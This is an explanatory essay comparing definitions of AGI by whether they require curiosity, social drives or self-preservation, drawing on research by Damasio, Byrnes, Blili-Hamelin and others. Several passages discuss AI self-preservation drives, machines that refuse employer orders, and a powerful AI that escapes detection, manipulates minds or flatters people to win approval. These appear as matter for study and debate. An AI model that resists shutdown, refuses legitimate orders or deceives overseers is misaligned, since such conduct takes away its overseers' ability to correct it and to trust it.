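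### Robots that can be damaged

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio are more hopeful about machines. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they observe that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals they are. They think an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have its own overarching goal of self-preservation. Living things pursue this goal through homeostasis, which keeps body temperature, energy and other conditions within limits compatible with life.

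Man and Damasio propose using the flexible materials of soft robotics to build robots that do something similar. Engineers usually make a robot resilient by adding armour or computing power. These designs would instead begin by "paradoxically, introducing vulnerability", according to a passage that Nerdist quotes. For example, skin that can tear would give a robot a reason to notice sharp edges.

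Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin had already described in 2014 how a learner could turn bodily needs into rewards. In the simplest case, with a single need, the reward is the amount by which an action brings the body closer to its ideal state:

$$r = |h^* - h_{\text{before}}| - |h^* - h_{\text{after}}|$$

Here $h$ is the state of the body and $h^*$ is the ideal. Suppose a robot's ideal battery charge is 80%. Charging from 30% to 60% earns a reward of 30, and charging from 80% to 100% earns −20. This gives the robot a drive to keep its battery near 80% rather than to get as much electricity as it can.

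This is a drive for self-preservation in the engineer's sense, because staying in good condition is part of the reward. Roli and colleagues would probably say that the goal still belongs to the designer, since a designer chose the figure of 80% and the robot doesn't make its own battery. They leave open the possibility of robots built from living cells.

Man and Damasio expect their robots to function better across a range of environments. Researchers could test this prediction by giving two robots the same body and learning program, rewarding one for keeping itself in good condition and the other for doing assigned tasks, and then putting both somewhere unfamiliar. If the first robot coped better, that would show that a stake in survival helps, but not that intelligence requires one.

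### Survival as a core directive

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* defines a truly intelligent system as one with five components. One is a set of "core directives", the hard-coded principles from which the system's other goals develop. In humans, these include self-preservation, resource acquisition and social connection. The other components are senses connected to action, knowledge that the system can reorganise, specialised modules and a layer that coordinates them. A system's level of AGI, from one to five, is the number of components it has.

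The scheme does not appear to require a drive to survive. None of the other four components depends on the directives, so a system that had those four and no directives would count as a Level 4 AGI. Only "True Intelligence", which requires at least Level 5, would exclude such a system. Directives also needn't concern survival, since the preprint suggests that one might be "a base-level programmed purpose". A machine whose basic purpose was to catalogue books could apparently qualify without any drive to preserve itself.

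Elsewhere, though, the preprint calls the directives "fundamental survival drives" and argues that no system can have lasting goals unless it stays intact and has enough energy. This is true, but it only makes survival a means to those goals, as it is for a worker on a long job.

A revised version of the preprint acknowledges that its list of directives resembles what safety researchers warn about, an agent that protects itself and gathers resources whatever its other goals. It therefore replaces resource acquisition with a need for *sufficient* resources, which stops motivating the system once it has enough, like the battery at 80%. It keeps the social directive, partly because a system whose needs include other agents' wellbeing would have different goals from one that treats them as obstacles.

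### A bacterium and a theorem-prover

A bacterium meets the self-maintenance requirement about as well as anything can. It takes in food, repairs its membrane, swims towards sugar and away from some poisons, and divides. It can't do algebra or plan for next week, and nobody would call it a general intelligence.

Staying alive doesn't reliably lead to general intelligence. Klotz (2026) points out in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that cyanobacteria have lasted about three billion years and horseshoe crabs more than 450 million without general intelligence, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years. Intelligence may even help individuals survive while making their species more likely to go extinct. Klotz cites research in which birds with relatively larger brains were less likely to die, and other research in which larger-brained mammals faced a greater risk of extinction, partly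 because they have fewer young and raise them slowly.

Klotz questions whether general intelligence is as valuable as people assume, not whether it requires a need to survive. Klotz's evidence concerns how long lineages last, whereas Roli and colleagues discuss how an individual organism maintains itself. They could accept all of this evidence, since they never claim that every self-maintaining system is highly intelligent. A counterexample to their view would be a system that is intelligent but doesn't maintain itself.

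Suppose a program proves a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades. A technician turns it off halfway through its next proof to replace a fan. The program doesn't resist, and in the morning it continues from a saved file. It has no drive to survive, yet it has produced a proof that would make a person famous.

A bacterium makes its own parts, while a program relies on a technician and an electricity company. This difference matters more than how easily each can be stopped and restarted, since laboratories routinely freeze bacteria and revive them years later.

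A theorem-prover is too narrow to be an AGI. Suppose its developers extended it until it could also diagnose diseases, learn unfamiliar games and repair a boiler through a robot arm, but it still let anyone switch it off. Each new ability would bring it closer to being an AGI under most of the other criteria, but none would help under this criterion until the system also had to keep itself in existence.

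### Discovery or stipulation?

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* answers this question for its own definition, which it calls "a stipulation". It doesn't claim that "intelligence" has always meant this. Anyone who prefers a different definition can therefore reject the directives without disputing any facts.

Roli and colleagues' case is harder to classify. They adopt a list of features of general intelligence that includes "autonomously defining and adjusting goals", which is a choice of definition. They then argue that only self-maintaining systems can do this and that improvisation depends on it. Both of these look like claims that evidence could overturn.

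Their treatment of possible counterexamples makes this doubtful. They hold that mathematical insight isn't algorithmic, and they quote Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem, comparing his work to stumbling around dark rooms until he found the light switch. A surprising proof by a machine would seem to count against them, but they say that AI systems can "easily fool us by mimicking creative behavior" while only making deductions. To the objection that a good enough imitation might be indistinguishable from a real agent, they reply that their theory explains more about living things. That may be a good reason to use the theory in biology, but it also means that no performance by a machine, however inventive, would have to change their minds, so the requirement works as a stipulation.

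*Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* similarly criticizes the stronger claim that mind and life are the same thing. Read strictly, this claim rules out artificial minds simply because machines have the wrong biology, so it is of little use to people studying what machines can do. The paper mentions an alternative in which bacteria are minimal agents, people are much more flexible ones, and the task for roboticists is to build the flexible kind without the biological foundation.

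*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* accepts that a system needs motivation but denies that it must come from survival. The paper treats creating new goals as a feature of *human* intelligence and says that an "uncaring computer algorithm that only does as instructed could be intelligent".

Its example is a language-model agent that a person asks to make a certain amount of money by a deadline. The agent finds customers for code fixes, writes small programs to sell, compares the returns and moves its effort to whatever pays best. The person carries out instructions, such as transferring money, but contributes no ideas. The example assumes that electricity and computing are essentially free, so the agent doesn't have to cover its own upkeep. If it had to pay for its server, it would have to stay solvent, but only to reach the target.

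This account of motivation seems better, since the agent can tell whether things are going well or badly even though it can't starve. It starts from a different definition of AGI, which doesn't require a system to set its own goals, so it doesn't refute Roli and colleagues' definition.

### Would a survivor be curious or sociable?

A system that has to survive might seem bound to become curious, because the world changes and food sources run out. Suppose an animal eats from a single patch of berries, carries three days' worth of fat and needs about five days to find another patch. It will starve if it starts looking only when the berries are gone, so it has to explore while it is still well fed.

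An animal's bodily needs alone won't make it explore when it is full. The homeostatic reward for eating more is then zero or negative, and wandering uses energy, which makes the reward negative. To explore, the animal needs either foresight like AIXI's or an extra drive that makes exploring attractive now. Evolution seems to have given many animals such a drive.

There is less reason to explore in a world that hardly changes. Klotz describes sulphur bacteria whose form has barely changed in about 2.3 billion years, apparently because their surroundings have been so stable. Simple reactions to the environment are enough in such places, and a large brain would waste energy.

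Even in a changing world, survival would justify only a narrow curiosity. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* observes that if people were *just* biological agents, only what affected their survival would matter to them. That would explain an interest in berries, but not in prime numbers. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* says that curiosity arises from the core directives, but the psychological theory it cites traces curiosity to needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others. Of these needs, only connection is on the paper's list of human directives.

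The link between survival and social drives depends on how a creature lives. A human baby dies without care, so evolution would have favored strong feelings between babies and parents. An octopus typically hatches without a parent to look after it and lives mostly alone, yet it is a clever hunter. A machine that depends on people for electricity and spare parts would have reason to stay on good terms with them, but it could do that with social skill and no affection. If it could generate its own power, it might not need social skill either.

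### Grades when survival is the test

The criterion requires self-preservation, so a system that didn't act to keep itself going would fail it, however capable it was. The grade is less certain for *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, because under its wording a programmed purpose could take the place of survival.

Curiosity is **needed only as a means**, and mainly in a world that changes. A system that can't plan ahead may need a built-in drive to explore before it is hungry, so a simple learner's grade could be "needed in training".

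Social drives are **not needed** by a system that can look after itself. They would be graded "built into the criterion" if a machine had to have all the human core directives, but the preprint that lists those directives doesn't require this.

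## The seven criteria compared

The table gives the grades for all seven criteria. "Means" stands for "needed only as a means" and "appearance" for "needed only in appearance".

| Criterion | Curiosity | Social drives | Self-preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing as human in conversation | Not needed | Appearance | Appearance |
| Matching an educated adult on cognitive tests | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
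| Achieving goals in any environment | Means | Not needed | Means |
| Doing most economically valuable work | Means | Appearance | Means |
| Doing science without human direction | Means | Not needed | Means |
| Open-ended learning with self-chosen goals | Built in | Not needed | Means |
| Keeping oneself in existence | Means | Not needed | Built in |

Only two of the 21 grades require the drive itself, in both cases because the definition includes it. In eight, the system must behave as if it had the drive, but some other goal can produce that behaviour. In three, it must show signs of the drive, and in the other eight it needs none of these. No criterion requires a real social drive, though two require a convincing imitation of one.

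The grade "needed in training" doesn't appear, but it's the one most likely to replace another. If developers had to build a machine that learned from scratch instead of from human writing, curiosity could become "needed in training" under every criterion except open-ended learning, whose definition already requires it.

### Four features that decide the grades

Which drives count as essential depends mostly on who sets the goals, whether the criterion tests learning or only the finished ability, whether people are judges or partners, and how long the system must run unaided.

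Curiosity matters more as people set fewer of a system's goals. In a medical exam, for example, a candidate who is given a list of symptoms and asked for a diagnosis doesn't need curiosity. If the examiners instead bring in a patient who says only that she feels tired, the candidate has to decide what to ask her and which tests to order. This takes the same medical knowledge, but the candidate now also needs curiosity as a means of reaching the diagnosis. Curiosity becomes part of the definition of AGI only if the system must also want knowledge for its own sake.

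Testing how a system learns can change a drive's grade even if the final exam doesn't change. Suppose the examiners admitted only machines that had never seen human writing and had learned everything through a camera and a microphone. Byrnes's argument about beginners would then apply, and curiosity would probably be needed in training. A drive to attend to people might also be needed, since a machine that ignored them would never learn to read.

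Whether people are judges or partners mainly affects the social drives. Scientific American quotes a 1970 prediction by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight." A machine can grease a car without seeming to care about anyone, but it would do badly at office politics if its colleagues thought it didn't care about them. If the economic criterion covered only work that clients receive as a finished file, such as translation, the grade for social drives would fall from "appearance" to "not needed". Even a long partnership doesn't require the drive itself unless the partner is paying for real concern, as the lonely widow was.

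Whether a system needs self-preservation depends on how long it must run and how much help it gets. If a cognitive exam lasted a year and no technician could enter the room, the candidate would have to look after itself to finish, so the grade for self-preservation would rise from "not needed" to "means". An even longer exam wouldn't raise that grade further. A system with a thousand-year task must survive that long, but its only reason to survive can be to finish the task.

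The same features can help grade a criterion that isn't among the seven. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) describes a "Modern Turing Test", proposed by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, in which a system has to turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 over several months. The testers set the goal and look only at the result, so curiosity should be needed only as a means. Self-preservation should get the same grade, because the test lasts months. Social drives should be needed in appearance if the system makes money by selling to people, and not at all if it trades shares.

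### Four imagined systems

Four imagined systems show how much the choice of criterion matters.

- **The answerer** knows as much as the best experts in every field and remembers what its users tell it. It does nothing between questions.
- **The agent** has the same knowledge and works for months at a time towards a goal its employer has set, such as running a profitable chain of bakeries. The employer supplies electricity and backups.
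- **The learner** has never received an instruction. It studies whatever it finds rewarding to learn, and so far it has mastered tides, knots and Latin verse but has taken no interest in tax.
- **The robot** finds sunlight to charge itself, replaces its own worn joints and keeps away from cliffs. It can't read.

| Criterion | Answerer | Agent | Learner | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing as human | Yes | Yes | Unlikely | No |
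| Cognitive tests | Yes | Yes | Unlikely | No |
| Goals in any environment | Low score | High score | Low score | Low score |
| Paid work | No | Yes | No | No |
| Science | No | Yes, given a broad goal | Perhaps | No |
| Open-ended learning | No | No | Yes | No |
| Keeping itself in existence | No | No | No | No |

The agent does well on five of the seven criteria without any of the three drives. Its result for science assumes that a goal such as "reduce deaths from infectious disease" is enough to lead it to ask good questions, which nobody has shown.

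The answerer would score high on achieving goals if the system included a person who kept asking it which lever to pull and then pulled that lever. The learner would also find the better lever, but it would stop pulling once it knew how the lever worked and so miss most of the reward.

The robot has a real drive to survive and is the only one of the four systems that looks after itself, but it has too little general ability to be an AGI under any of the criteria. This partly reflects how the systems were specified. If the robot had the answerer's knowledge, it would qualify under the survival criterion, at least for those who don't also require it to manufacture itself.

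The fifth candidate is an ordinary person. She can pass as human, learn for fun and keep herself alive, but she doesn't outperform other people at most jobs and has probably never made a scientific discovery. She and the agent pass almost opposite sets of tests. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* objects to definitions that demand things only geniuses can do, and the science criterion comes close to doing so. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, ask whether humans are truly general and conclude that AGI is a flawed concept for describing the future of AI.

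People who agree on a criterion can still disagree about whether a system meets it. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, describes a dispute around the start of 2026 over Claude Opus 4.5. Dean Ball claimed that the model was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. The newsletter disagreed, citing the same definition. The definition's phrase "highly autonomous" is loose enough to allow both readings, and anyone who reads it loosely will also find fewer drives essential. The policy researcher Helen Toner thinks people should stop using the term "AGI" because different listeners imagine totally different things.

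### Which drives will developers build?

If AGI doesn't require sympathy or guilt, developers may leave them out. In *Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes expects developers to do this with AGI that works like the brain.

Byrnes argues that researchers will take the most direct path to capable systems, which bring them publications, jobs and grants. That path leaves out sympathy, since nobody knows exactly how the brain produces it and an AGI would work without it. He expects developers to ignore the problem until they have an AGI running and then scramble to solve it. They might run out of time, because the brain circuits involved could be very complicated.

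Byrnes doesn't think a clever machine built without social drives would reason its way to decency. *New version of Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* traces all human desires, even those for compassion and justice, to the brain's reward function. If someone said you ought to put pebbles in your ears, and the only reason given was that there aren't any in there yet, you wouldn't do it, because that reason doesn't appeal to anything you already want. Byrnes thinks moral arguments would fail in the same way with a machine that had no social drives, which could answer every quiz question about fairness correctly without wanting to be fair.

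The grades support Byrnes's premise, since none of the seven criteria gives a developer a reason to build real sympathy. They also suggest that a company could gain a great deal from a machine that seems to care, whether or not it does, because two of the criteria reward the appearance of social drives.

Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" gives another reason to expect developers to leave out human drives. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues summarise it, building human-like processes into AI may satisfy researchers, but general methods that use more computing power tend to work much better.

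However, developers also add things that capability doesn't require. They already train chatbots partly on people's approval, because customers prefer a pleasant assistant. This is some evidence against a strict version of Byrnes's prediction. It's weaker evidence that developers will add sympathy, since a machine can win approval by flattering people.

Jacob Cannell is more hopeful that designers will build in altruism and empathy. In an exchange with Byrnes, he accepted that a machine could be powerful without circuits for either. He agreed when Byrnes took him to mean that the people who build AGI will choose to include them, but added that not all researchers seem to care about this, though he thinks they should try. He also expects empathy to be more fragile than curiosity as a system grows, because empathy relies on the system's learned understanding of other minds.

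Byrnes agrees that people will want to put altruism in. He worries that they won't know how, and that some will leave it out just to see what happens. So the two men mostly agree about what designers will want, but it remains uncertain whether the designers can add altruism in time.

### How hard would sympathy be to build?

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* argues, as Byrnes does, that AI safety can learn a lot from how the brain's innate part trains the rest. Byrnes's July 2026 *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* shows that no one is close to a working design.

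Byrnes concentrates on two rewards. "Sympathy Reward" makes other people's pleasure pleasant and their suffering unpleasant. "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant when other people feel good about you. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* gives the example of talking to Zoe while you are both paying attention to each other. If she seems happy, you feel good, so you come to want her to like you and what you are doing. Byrnes says this eventually grows into pride and a wish to follow social norms.

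The first difficulty is signalling to the reward program when Zoe is happy. A system that learns from scratch stores its knowledge as unlabelled patterns, and a programmer can't know in advance which pattern will represent Zoe's happiness. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) calls this the "symbol grounding problem". Byrnes leans towards examining the trained system's internals and labelling the relevant patterns. That would be easier with a complete model of human emotions, which he says nobody has.

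The system also has to feel sympathy for the right things. If its sympathy is too narrow, it may care about people as little as most people care about bacteria. If it's too broad, it may spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

Even well-aimed sympathy could be disastrous by itself. A powerful machine that only wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward could counteract this by making the machine respect what people want. But the risk of getting caught helps keep people honest when they have roughly equal power, and a far more powerful machine might never get caught, or might alter people's brains so that they admired it. Byrnes concludes that pride in being honest could survive such an imbalance, but only in certain set-ups.

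His favourite plan is to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", an AGI that wants to understand the risks from superintelligence and tell people about them, whether or not they want to hear about them. He expects the plan to fail, but every alternative he can think of seems worse.

The plan gives something close to curiosity a new role in supporting honesty. Any goal-seeking system will try to avoid confusion that gets in its way. Byrnes wants one that dislikes confusion even when it isn't an obstacle, because he thinks that in people this dislike can grow into pride in being honest and clear with others. If he's right, an instrumental goal could replace curiosity in a system's work but not its contribution to honesty. A designer might then want the drive even under criteria that don't require it.

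*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests that designers may not need to copy human motives at all. Its standard is whether an AI's motives lead to safe behaviour on every dangerous input the AI actually meets, meaning any input that gives it a chance to go rogue. This is more demanding than "needed only in appearance", because the behaviour has to stay safe when nobody is judging it. The essay acknowledges that its argument leaves some concerns unresolved, such as the possibility that an AI with some long-term goal might find a harmful plan that its other scruples happen to allow.

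### Choosing a definition to get an answer

If the criterion decides which drives are essential, people might choose a criterion to get the answer they want. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that values enter every definition of AGI anyway. They compare intelligence to health, because calling someone healthy or intelligent both describes and praises them. For example, OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which implies that unpaid care for one's own father matters less than paid care for a stranger.

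Several of the choices Blili-Hamelin and colleagues identify are also choices about drives. Under what they call the "instrumentality thesis", intelligence is purely a means to whatever goals an agent has. Legg and Hutter's definition adopts this thesis, so a system can score highly without judging whether its goals are good. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that the ability to judge goals could also count as intelligence. An agent with that ability might refuse an employer's order, and they ask whether people want completely subservient machines or ones that help decide what is worth doing.

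Most tests examine one system working alone, while some thinkers attribute intelligence to groups such as firms. If a firm is tested, its human staff can supply the curiosity and sympathy. AGI can also be defined either by results or by human-like processes, and a definition based only on results cannot include a drive as a requirement.

People can therefore choose a criterion to get the answer they want. They can make curiosity essential by writing "for its own sake" into the definition, or make no drive essential by choosing a written exam. Some people are open about such motives. Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, calls his announcement that AGI has arrived "strategic" as well as sincere.

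Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that whether human-like results require human-like processes is an empirical question, and that it is bad practice to settle such questions by definition. Even if a definition of AGI requires curiosity, only building systems that learn from scratch would show whether they can succeed without it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also want the people whom AI will affect to help decide what kinds of machine are worth building, and they doubt that openness by experts is enough. They cite research finding that 89% of government reviews of the UN climate panel's summary for policymakers came from developed nations. A broader group might well ask for machines with real sympathy, but it wouldn't need to put sympathy into the definition of AGI. The law can likewise keep cars without brakes off the road without denying that they are cars. A rule requiring sympathy would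 be harder to enforce than one requiring brakes, because an inspector can test brakes but may be unable to tell sympathy from a good imitation.
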